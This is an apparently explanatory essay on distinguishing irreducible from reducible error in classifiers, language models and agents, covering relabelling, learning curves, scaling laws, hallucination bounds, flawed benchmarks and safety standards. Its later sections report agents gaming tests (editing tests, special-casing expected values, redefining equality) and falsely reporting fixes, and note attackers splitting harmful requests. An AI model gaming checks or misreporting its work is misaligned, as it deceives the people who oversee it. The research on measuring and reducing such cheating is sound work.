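A single failure is rarely irreducible in itself, because a different rule could have avoided it. Suppose that 1,000 nearly identical camera images each have a 0.2 probability that a hazard is present. The best rule outputs "no hazard" for all of them and fails on about 200. A rule that always output "hazard" would get those 200 right but fail on the other 800. No rule can achieve a failure rate below one in five on these images.

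A model that raised the alarm on 100 of these images at random would produce about 80 false alarms and 180 misses, for a total of about 260 failures, 60 more than the best rule. All 100 alarms would be poor decisions, including the 20 or so that happened to be right, so a developer who looks only at failures will miss part of the defect. Finding all of it requires checking, for each case, whether the model gave the best answer available from its input.

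### Relabelling a sample of cases

People can often answer that question by labelling the cases again.

1. Draw a random sample of failures and a random sample of successes. Mix them, so that reviewers do not know which cases the model got wrong, and add some cases with known answers as controls.
2. Ask at least three qualified people to label every case separately from exactly what the model received, with the same crop, resolution and number of frames. Hide the recorded label and the model's output, and allow "cannot tell" as an answer.
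3. Give the reviewers more information, such as the full-size image, the frames before and after, or the site's records, and ask again.
4. Compare both rounds with the recorded label and sort each case using the table below.

| First round | Second round | Category | What a failure points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any answer | The recorded label is wrong | Wrong label | The test set |
| Reviewers agree on the recorded label | No change | Clear from the input | The model |
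| Reviewers disagree, cannot tell or agree on a different answer | The new information confirms the recorded label | Ambiguous until more information is given | The inputs |
| Reviewers disagree or cannot tell | Still no agreement | Ambiguous throughout | The labelling rule or the operating conditions |

The second round is needed because an image can mislead everyone, as with the worker in grey overalls against a grey wall. If the next frame shows the worker stepping away from the wall, the recorded label "hazard" was right, and a developer who stopped after the first round would have wrongly changed it.

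Reviewers can also be right by luck. With two classes, three people who are guessing will all match the recorded label one time in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The case then looks clear even though none of them could tell what it showed. The "cannot tell" option makes this less common, and the controls show how often it still happens.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used controls to check a volunteer who relabelled images from two difficult test sets. The volunteer missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels among the controls but never rejected a correct one. Allowing for such misses raised the estimated share of wrong labels in part of one test set from 41% to 57%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 90%. In the other test set, the volunteer could not decide on 60 of 200 images, so the share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the 60 were mislabelled.

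### Why failures collect wrong labels

Wrong labels are much more common among failures than in the test set as a whole, because a model that gives the right answer for a mislabelled image counts as failing. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller audited ten test sets and showed that wrong labels can change how models rank.

The most thorough recent audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), covers the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any class. Guo then used the new labels to examine the failures of 66 image classifiers.

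| Images | Share of all images | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% |
| Failures of one ResNet-50, a widely used network | About 25% | 28% |
| Failures shared by all 66 classifiers | 3.8% | 61% |

Out of every 100 images, the ResNet-50 therefore fails on about 7 of the 11 with wrong labels, but on only 18 of the 89 with correct ones. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. If every available model fails on the same cases, the developer should suspect the labels before concluding that the errors are irreducible.

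Wrong labels can account for a large share of failures even when they are rare in the test set overall. In CIFAR-10, only 0.8% of test labels differ from the most common human answer, but about half of the images that Guo's strictest combinations of classifiers failed on had wrong labels. The shares depend on who does the relabelling. For 86% of images, an earlier relabelling of ImageNet agrees with the new one about whether the original label is right. Under the earlier relabelling, the 61% in the table would be 69%.

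Images that a model is scored as getting right can also have wrong labels. Guo rescored the best model on part of ImageNet-Hard, a test set of difficult images, accepting only classes that annotators had found in each image. This turned 26% of the model's errors into successes and 13% of its successes into errors, so its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

Models can do some of the relabelling, but not reliably. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to judge labels on ImageNet images that classifiers found difficult. When both called a label wrong, they were right 86% of the time, and they found 68% of the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, another difficult test set, they found only one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had identified.

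### A worked example

Suppose a warehouse camera classifier fails on 500 of 10,000 test cases, and reviewers sort a random sample of 200 failures.

| Category | Failures | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 30 | 15% | 11% to 21% |
| Clear from the input | 120 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| Ambiguous until more information is given | 35 | 17.5% | 13% to 23% |
| Ambiguous throughout | 15 | 7.5% | 5% to 12% |

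About 60% of the failures, or 3.0 of the 5 percentage points, suggest a defect in the model. If the Bayes error were estimated at 3.5%, only 1.5 points would be excess error, so the 3.0 points found here would cast doubt on that estimate. The two figures could both be right only if the reviewers would have made new mistakes on cases the model got right. The sample of successes can show whether they would have.

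Better inputs might have prevented the 35 failures that more information resolved, but only if the system could have had that information in time. An earlier frame or a second camera could help the classifier, but a frame from three seconds later would come too late.

Some of the 50 ambiguous failures may also be excess error. Suppose that 10 of 200 sampled successes are also ambiguous. Scaling up to the whole test set gives about 475 ambiguous successes and 125 ambiguous failures, so the model fails on about 21% of ambiguous cases. If the best rule would fail on 20% of ambiguous cases, almost all of the ambiguous failures are unavoidable with the present camera. If it would fail on 10%, about half are excess.

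Wrong labels among the successes also affect the error rate. With two classes, a wrong label makes a correct prediction look like a failure and an incorrect one look like a success. Correcting the labels on the failures removes about 75 errors. If 4 of the 200 checked successes have wrong labels, correcting all the successes adds about 190 errors, and the error rate rises from 5% to 6.2%. The 95% interval for 4 cases in 200 puts the corrected rate between about 4.8% and 9.0%, so the developer should check more successes before reporting it.

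When there are many classes, the model and the label may both be wrong. Volkov and colleagues found that models gave a correct class for only 29% to 46% of the images whose original label was wrong.

### What reviewers can miss

A model may be able to classify a case that people find ambiguous, as with the Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures. Volkov and colleagues describe a study in which trained annotators looked again at difficult images where their labels differed from those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. The annotators accepted the model's answer, at least in part, about half the time.

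It is safer to show reviewers a model's answer only after they have recorded their own. Volkov and colleagues showed predictions to their annotators as optional suggestions and acknowledge that these may have influenced the labels.

The reviewer's expertise matters as well. One ImageNet photograph had the label "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly distinguish from a sidewinder. The annotators confirmed that the snake was a sidewinder by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, but a snake expert might have recognised the species from the image alone. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) left most fine-grained wildlife classes out of its relabelling because they are hard to annotate. A safety case cannot leave out difficult inputs, so the developer has to find reviewers qualified to judge them.

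Running a different model on the ambiguous cases is a useful check, provided that those cases include the original model's successes as well as its failures. With two classes, a model that gave the opposite answer on all 125 ambiguous failures would get every one right, however poor it was. If the new model fails on only 60 of all 600 ambiguous cases, the images contain information the reviewers missed.

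### Testing by intervention

The most direct way to show that an error is reducible is to reduce it. The developer can collect more data for a group of cases where the model performs poorly, train a larger model, combine several models or change the training method.

The group should be defined by the input or the operating conditions, not by the correct label. A group that contains only missed people will improve after any change that makes the model raise the alarm more often, even if false alarms increase elsewhere. The comparison should also use fresh cases. A group chosen for its many failures will usually do better the second time even without a repair, because part of its poor result was chance.

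Suppose the developer adds training images from the cold store and tests both versions of the model on 400 new images from there. The old model fails on 120 and the new one on 48, because retraining corrected 80 failures and introduced 8. The failure rate falls from 30% to 12%, a drop of 18 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 14 to 22. That part of the old error was reducible, whatever the estimated Bayes error was. The remaining 12% may or may not be reducible.

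Existing models can also provide evidence that failures are fixable. Volkov and colleagues identified 284 single-label images in which people had to read text to recognise the object. EfficientNetV2, trained on labelled photographs, failed on 18.0% of them, while SigLIP2, trained on images paired with text, failed on 3.5%. Different training could therefore have prevented most of EfficientNetV2's failures on these images.

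Correcting the training labels is another possible repair. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) flags a training label as suspect when the changes it would cause in the network look more like those of another class. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, this method scored a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one 94% to 96% of the time. Ranking labels by the model's loss did so at most 76% of the time. Retraining without the flagged examples raised test accuracy by up to 47 points.

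If the developer replaces hard labels with soft ones, any improvement could come from recording uncertainty or from the new votes correcting wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) note in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* that earlier studies had not separated these effects. After separating them, they found that soft labels still improved accuracy, but that their main benefits were better calibration on difficult cases and more consistent training.

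Combining models gives a minimum for the reducible error. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what actually happens. They show that

average excess loss of the members = gain from combining them + excess loss of the combination.

If an ensemble's members have an average loss of 0.30, the ensemble has a loss of 0.27, and the lowest possible loss is 0.20, combining the members reveals only 0.03 of the 0.10 reducible loss. The other 0.07 comes from errors that remain after averaging, including those that all the members share. In most of the comparisons, a single larger model did better than an ensemble with the same total size or training cost.

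A failed repair proves much less than a successful one. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models with many combinations of training settings. With only 4 combinations for each model size, the usual improvement with size was not visible. With 64 it was clear but imprecise, and accurate predictions of larger models' results required 256. A team that trains one larger model with default settings and sees no improvement has hardly tested whether a larger model would help. Adding data can fail because the usual data source never covers the relevant region, as in Young's example.

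### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes with the number of training examples, n. Developers often fit the formula

error = c + a/nᵇ

and treat the floor, c, as the error that would remain with unlimited data. Even an exact value of c would be only an upper bound on the Bayes error, because it applies to one training method and one source of data.

In practice, the fitted error floor, c, is very uncertain. For example, if the error is 10% with 5,000 examples and 8% with 10,000, the fitted floor depends heavily on a third measurement.

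| Error with 20,000 examples | Predicted error with 40,000 | Fitted floor |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 6.1% | 5.0% |
| 6.6% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 6.4% | 5.1% | 0% |

On a test set of 10,000 cases, sampling error alone is about half a percentage point either way, so the same model could easily produce any of these three measurements. The predictions for 40,000 examples differ by one point, but the floors differ by five. A developer can use the curve to help decide whether to pay for twice as much data, but not to support a claim that 5% is irreducible.

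Lourie and colleagues found the same pattern in curves that relate loss to model size. Curves fitted to separate sets of training runs agreed near the data but had very different floors. The researchers conclude that an estimated floor is unreliable until the curve begins to level off.

A learning curve that levels off doesn't prove that the remaining error is irreducible either. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) contains learning curves for 265 datasets, mostly tables of data. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from the expected shape, in which error keeps falling, but more slowly, as training data is added. Some rose to a peak before falling again, and others dropped suddenly. For a simple type of neural network, the share was 28%. A developer who stopped adding data just before a sudden drop would mistake a temporary plateau for the lowest achievable error.

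The shape of a learning curve does not reveal its cause. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) identifies three mechanisms that produce curves of the same form, including rare situations and differences between learners. If rare situations are the cause, deliberately collecting examples of them may reduce the error much faster than the curve predicts.

### Uncertainty scores for individual cases

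Relabelling is slow, so developers want a score that separates reducible from irreducible uncertainty automatically. The usual method is a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random initial weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it as the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty in neural networks.

*JUCAL* (2026) describes two patterns in the outputs. If every network gives each class a similar probability, the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If each network is confident but they disagree, it counts as epistemic. The standard calculation uses entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for a fair coin toss:

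epistemic score = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions.

The second term is the aleatoric score. If ten networks all give a hazard probability of 0.5, the aleatoric score is 1 bit and the epistemic score is 0. If five give 0.99 and the other five give 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the aleatoric score is 0.08 bits and the epistemic score is 0.92.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested whether the scores really separate the two sources. They varied the amount of training data, which should change only the epistemic score, and then the share of randomly changed labels, which should change only the aleatoric one. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic score behaved almost exactly as it should. The aleatoric score did not, because it also changed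 almost in step with accuracy when only the amount of data varied.

The results were worse for networks that started from the same pretrained weights, a common way to save time and data. The two scores were almost completely entangled. The aleatoric score fell as the training set grew, so errors that more data would remove looked irreducible. de Jong and colleagues conclude that such scores are "not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box" in high-stakes uses. Their tests also measured averages over whole datasets, so even a good result would not show that the scores can sort individual failures.

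Shared training is a problem because it makes networks agree more. According to a formula that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted to small language models, networks that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than fully separate ones. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that even separate networks capture only the variation caused by randomness in training, not the variation that would come from a different dataset, although the variation from training appears to be larger. Young proves that in a simple linear model with more weights than examples, doubling the size of the random starting weights quadruples the variance between networks, even though the data have not changed.

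Ensembles are also a poor substitute for asking people. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), removing the component trained to predict aleatoric uncertainty lowered the model's correlation on that part of the task from 0.785 to 0.356. Disagreement within the ensemble did not make up for the loss.

Strong disagreement still suggests a model defect, because networks that confidently give different answers to the same input cannot all have the right probabilities. Agreement is not evidence that an error is irreducible, since the networks may share a mistake. Developers can therefore use the disagreement scores to find likely model defects quickly, but they should calculate the share of failures in each category only from the random sample.

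## Applying the distinction to language models and agents

A language model generates text in response to a written prompt, and an agent is a language model that can also use tools, such as a code editor. The Bayes error formula assumes one correct label per case, but many responses to a prompt may be acceptable. The prompt may also leave out part of what the user wants, and the person or program that grades the response can make mistakes.

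### Turning open-ended output into a defined question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of hidden intent. A user asks about phones, meaning land lines, but receives an answer about cellphones. Nobody could detect this error from the prompt and response alone.

The definition of the Bayes error can be extended to such cases. Let a(r, x) be the probability that response r to prompt x is acceptable, given everything that the prompt leaves open. Then

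lowest failure rate = E[1 − max a(r, x)],

where the maximum runs over all permitted responses. This equals the Bayes error when the response is a single label and only one label is correct. With open-ended output, one response may suit several kinds of user. Suppose 60% of the people who send the phone question mean cellphones. An answer about cellphones alone fails 40% of the time, but an answer that covers both kinds of phone could satisfy almost everyone. So could a question asking which kind the user means.

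The developer therefore has to fix four things before discussing a limit:

1. **The prompts.** State which prompts the system will receive and how often. For an agent, include the files and systems it starts with.
2. **The grading rule.** Kalai and colleagues count a biography as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, but note that it would be natural to consider degrees.
3. **The available information.** This includes the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and anything the agent can find out with its tools.
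4. **The permitted actions.** State whether the system may ask a question, abstain or hand the task to a person, and what each of these costs.

The grader's mistakes need a separate estimate. If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable responses, even a perfect system will have a measured failure rate of 10%. A better grader can remove that 10%, but a model could do so only by exploiting the grader's mistakes.

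### The constant in scaling laws

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often known as the Chinchilla paper, fits the loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

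where N is the number of parameters (adjustable weights) in the model and D is the number of training tokens. The constant E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. Researchers often call it the irreducible loss.

An influential 2020 scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues was a power law without this constant, according to *Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024). Leaving out the constant changes the other fitted values. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six models with and without it, the exponent for model size differed by nearly a factor of two.

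The Chinchilla paper interprets E as the entropy of natural text, which measures how unpredictable the text is, not how often a model fails. If a sentence begins "The inspection is on" and each of the five weekdays is equally likely to come next, the next word has an entropy of 2.3 bits, even though any weekday would make an acceptable sentence. Conversely, a model that reached the lowest possible loss would generate false and harmful statements as often as they occur in its training text.

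Estimates of the constant also vary with the text, the unit and the formula. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits a constant of about 1.87 nats per token for C4, a collection of web pages. This corresponds to a typical probability of 15% for the actual next token, but it does not mean that 85% of a model's answers are wrong. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) reports 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character for C4 with four families of models, 0.69 for Wikipedia and 1.20 for poetry. The family with the highest figure per token had the lowest per character, because models divide text into tokens differently.

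In November 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used an extrapolated value of 0.593 bits per byte. The best released model they measured on the same text, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte. Only the second figure is a measurement, and it is an upper bound on the text's entropy.

The extrapolated constant depends on the chosen curve. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) obtained a substantial constant with the Chinchilla formula and one close to zero with another. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula predicted the losses of large training runs poorly, and did worse the further it extrapolated.

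More context can lower the entropy itself, just as a second sensor can lower the Bayes error. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) found that different kinds of model converged on the same curve for how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as the preceding text gets longer. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the remaining loss into a "resolvable" part and a "subjective" part, and a larger model reduces neither. If the subjective part alone is too large for the intended use, the paper recommends redefining the task so the system no longer has to make the subjective choice.

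### Variation between repeated samples

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because software usually chooses each token at random according to the model's probabilities. This randomness comes from the system, not from missing information in the prompt. Always choosing the most probable token removes most of it, and voting among several answers reduces it.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of five samples is wrong 16% of the time, and the majority of 15 is wrong 5% of the time. But if each sample is wrong 70% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 84% of the time. Voting returns the model's more likely answer more often than a single sample would, whether or not that answer is correct.

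Kalai and colleagues describe an error that voting could not fix. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, counts letters reliably. The error was therefore reducible, but repeated sampling would never have shown this.

Variation between a model's answers can also show when it should abstain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they were not. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. Most of its wrong answers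 were therefore avoidable without changing the model or the questions. An agent has to run this check before taking any action it cannot undo, such as sending a payment.

### Facts missing from the training data

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the rate of hallucinations in base models, which developers have trained only to predict text and not yet to act as assistants.

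The proof starts by turning the model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors. The test set for this classifier is half valid statements and half randomly chosen errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

generated errors ≥ 2 × classification error − (valid statements/possible errors) − δ,

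where δ measures one kind of miscalibration. If the model cannot distinguish valid statements from errors, it will also generate errors.

Birthdays are a good example, because no pattern connects a person with a date. A model has no way to work out a birthday that is absent from its training data. To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing: the share of examples that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next example will be new. If s is the share of N training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, then with at least 99% probability

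generated errors ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays).

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the hallucination rate is at least 20%. The correction terms matter for smaller datasets. If δ is zero, the bound is 18.0% with 100 million training examples and 7.7% with a million. With 100,000, it is negative, so it is uninformative.

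The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact is random and independent of the others, and that each fact can be written in only one way. It also assumes that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucinations if the data contain errors or if facts have several wordings. Data without errors are not necessarily true, though. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of this framework counts any statement the source of the training text can produce as a fact, whether or not it is true.

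Abstaining escapes the bound because it makes δ large. δ is the difference between how often the model generates the responses to which it gives a high probability and how often those responses occur in the training data. If "I don't know" makes up 10% of the training responses and a model outputs it for every question, δ is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the lower bound falls below zero. This model never hallucinates, but it is useless. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful model that combines a database of answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else.

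"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concludes that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". Training to predict text tends to keep the theorem's miscalibration term, δ, small, but later training does not have to. δ depends on how often the model generates certain responses, so a model with a large δ could still report accurate confidence in its answers.

The hallucination bound is also different from the Bayes error. If a question identifies a person, it determines their birthday, so the Bayes error is zero. The model lacks data, as in Young's example of the hidden bit, and a search tool may be able to supply it. If no source has the answer, this limits accuracy, but the model doesn't have to make a false statement. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable,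 but that models can abstain.

Developers have had little incentive to train models to abstain, because most benchmarks give no credit for it. They also don't penalize wrong answers, so guessing can only raise the score. In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues also stated the scoring rule in the prompt. When a wrong answer lost 3 points and a correct one gained 1, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than a program that always abstained would have scored.

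### Faulty tests and false ceilings

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects. An agent receives the code and a description of a problem, and hidden tests check its solution. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could suggest that models were approaching a limit.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

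| Flaw | Share of audited tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description does not mention |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The description covers one bug, but the tests check the fixes for three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

A model that failed only these 82 tasks would score 83.6%. Faulty tests could therefore explain most of the failures of a model that scores 80.9%. A developer who called those failures irreducible would be blaming the difficulty of programming for failures that faulty tests caused.

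The false ceiling was also not firm, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning included details from the software's release notes. The US standards agency NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information it was not meant to have. Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, so neither effect can be measured from the score alone.

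OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, more than the roughly 70% that are sound, so they must have passed some broken ones. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete solutions. A developer therefore cannot calculate a ceiling on scores by subtracting the share of broken tasks from 100%, and has to classify each flaw by whether it makes the task harder or easier to pass.

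### Benchmarks with a known ceiling

Researchers can also introduce irreducible error on purpose. If they know the highest expected score for an honest system, a clearly higher score reveals a leak or cheating. *ProbabilityBench* describes two benchmarks of this kind. CapBencher randomly marks one of several valid answers as correct, and CapCode randomises the tests for programming tasks.

For example, suppose a benchmark question is "Name a prime number between 10 and 14." Both 11 and 13 are correct, but the benchmark accepts only one, chosen by a coin toss. On 1,000 such questions, a system without access to the recorded answers would average at most 50%. It would rarely score above 53% by chance, so a score of 60% would be strong evidence that the system had access to the recorded answers.

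*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written description, and tells the agent to follow the description. In one version, a test expects a wrong value. In another, two tests require different results from the same function call. Any solution that passes must violate the description, so the maximum pass rate for an agent that follows the description is zero.

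When the ceiling is zero, any pass must be a cheat, whereas on a benchmark with a ceiling of 50%, a cheat could be mistaken for an honest pass. The result still depends on the altered tasks being truly impossible. Zhong and colleagues removed altered SWE-bench tasks that the original solution or an empty one could pass, but they could not run this check on the tasks from LiveCodeBench.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong expected value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value. Some agents edited the tests even though they were told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected value, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

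### Harmful compliance and deception

If a request is clearly harmful and an agent is permitted to decline it, the lowest possible failure rate on that request is zero. Every act of compliance is excess error, even if it happens only once in 10,000 samples. A developer might argue that an agent will always carry out a few harmful requests or make a few deceptive reports because no system is perfect, but that does not make compliance with such a request irreducible error.

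The same reasoning applies to deception. An agent that deletes a failing test and then reports that it has fixed the bug could have reported the deletion instead, because it had a record of its actions. A false report caused by a faulty tool is not deception if the agent had no way to detect the fault, and the error may have been unavoidable.

The experiments by Zhong and colleagues support treating cheating as reducible. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with the loosest prompt, but only 1% of the time with instructions to stop and explain any flawed tests. The loosest prompt also included an instruction to pass all the tests, which partly excuses the cheating, but GPT-5 still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers left that instruction out.

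Giving the agent an explicit way to stop also reduced cheating. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a person, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less, but one failed remedy does not show that its cheating was irreducible. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks.

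Even if the lowest possible failure rate is zero, developers may not know how to reach it. They may have no training method that removes the last failures, and their tests may miss some. They should report such failures as unsolved defects.

A system that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request, so the requirement also has to limit wrongful refusals. Once it limits both errors, a real classification limit can arise.

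### Harmful and harmless requests that look identical

Suppose 1,000 people send an assistant the same request for details of the security flaws in a certain router. Of these, 980 want to protect their own router and 20 want to break into someone else's. If the assistant has only the text and must either help or refuse, its lowest possible error rate is 2%, which it reaches by helping all 1,000.

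That may not be the least harmful policy. Suppose that helping an attacker does 100 times as much harm as refusing an owner, that 90% of owners can prove they own the router, and that 5% of attackers can produce a convincing forgery.

| Policy | Attackers helped | Owners refused | Total errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 980 | 980 | 980 |
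| Help only with proof of ownership | 1 | 98 | 99 | 198 |

The third policy also uses proof of ownership, so the 2% limit for the text alone does not apply to it. Asking users about their purpose would help less if attackers could give the same answer as owners. Giving instructions for installing the security update might also avoid the choice, since they could satisfy most owners and be of little use to attackers.

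The 2% is hard to estimate because developers rarely learn what a user intended. Annotators' votes would measure how suspicious the request looks, not how many of its senders are attackers. Most requests also never repeat word for word, so the data alone cannot prove that the two groups are indistinguishable, as with camera images.

The proportion can also change. If the assistant starts refusing one wording, attackers can copy the wording of requests that it accepts. They can also split a harmful task into several messages that each look harmless. The limit for a single message does not apply to a system that can read the whole conversation, because the messages together may make the purpose clear.

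A developer who claims that some refusal errors are irreducible needs evidence that harmless users and people who misuse the system send requests it cannot tell apart, even with all the information available to it. One way to get this evidence is to compare requests from accounts later confirmed to have misused the system with similar requests from ordinary users. The developer also has to show that no permitted response, such as a partial answer or a request for proof, would serve the harmless users without helping those who misuse the system.

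## Writing and reviewing the safety argument

After estimating the limit and sorting the failures, a developer has to turn the results into an argument that a reviewer can check. The argument may involve four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The failure rate is below a stated bound.
2. Part of the failure rate is irreducible.
3. Further reduction is not reasonably practicable.
4. The remaining risk is acceptable.

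### Why "irreducible" does not mean "acceptable"

Suppose no classifier could have an error rate below 2.6% on the images from a warehouse camera. None of the other three claims follows from this. The developer's own model might still fail on 30% of cases, because a lower bound on the Bayes error does not limit how high a particular model's error can be. Further reduction might be cheap, since a second camera could resolve most of the ambiguous images. The remaining risk might be intolerable. If the vehicle handles 1,000 cases a day, even the best possible classifier would make about 26 mistakes a day, and some of them could cause collisions.

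A system can also be acceptable when all of its error is fixable. If a model fails once in ten million cases and each failure causes only a brief stop, a reviewer can approve it without knowing the Bayes error.

Showing that some error is irreducible has a narrower use, which is to rule out remedies that change only the model.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Safety engineers often decide how far to reduce a risk using the principle that it should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The principle divides risks into three bands. If a risk is above an upper limit, nobody may run the system, however expensive it would be to make it safer. If it is below a lower limit, the developer needs to do little more. Between the two limits, the developer must adopt every available safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

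For example, suppose adding a second camera to every vehicle in a fleet would prevent an expected 0.5 serious injuries. The reviewer values preventing one such injury at €200,000, and considers a cost grossly disproportionate if it exceeds three times the benefit. The benefit is €100,000, so the developer must install the cameras unless they cost more than €300,000.

Improving the model cannot reduce its error below the Bayes error, but adding a second camera may. The Bayes error counts misses and false alarms equally, so a developer who considers misses worse should use the cost-weighted limit instead.

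Other criteria set a fixed target. *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) mentions two alongside ALARP. *Globalement au moins aussi bon* requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. Minimum endogenous mortality allows a technical system to add only slightly to people's existing risk of death. Irreducible failures count in full under all three.

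### ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the EU AI Act

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022) applies to road vehicles that rely on complex sensors and algorithms. It covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle. Its goal is the absence of "unreasonable risk", which the standard defines by reference to "valid societal moral concepts".

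Developers show this through an acceptance criterion and one or more validation targets. The criterion expresses a reasonable level of risk, either as a number, such as an accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics, or as a principle, such as ALARP. A validation target is a value that developers can test, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length.

ISO 21448's definitions make no exception for irreducible error. A "performance insufficiency" is a technical limitation that contributes to hazardous behaviour, and ISO gives the limited range of a sensor as an example. An error that no classifier could avoid with that sensor therefore still counts as a performance insufficiency. The standard's headings for safety measures include modifying the system, restricting its functions and handing over authority, all of which can help when retraining cannot.

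A companion document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), deals with unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by AI components. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a "convincing safety assurance claim for the absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 21448 has the same goal. Neither document covers warehouse vehicles, but developers of those vehicles can borrow the concepts. In October 2025 ISO listed ISO 21448 for revision, and in February 2026 it listed ISO/PAS 8800 as well.

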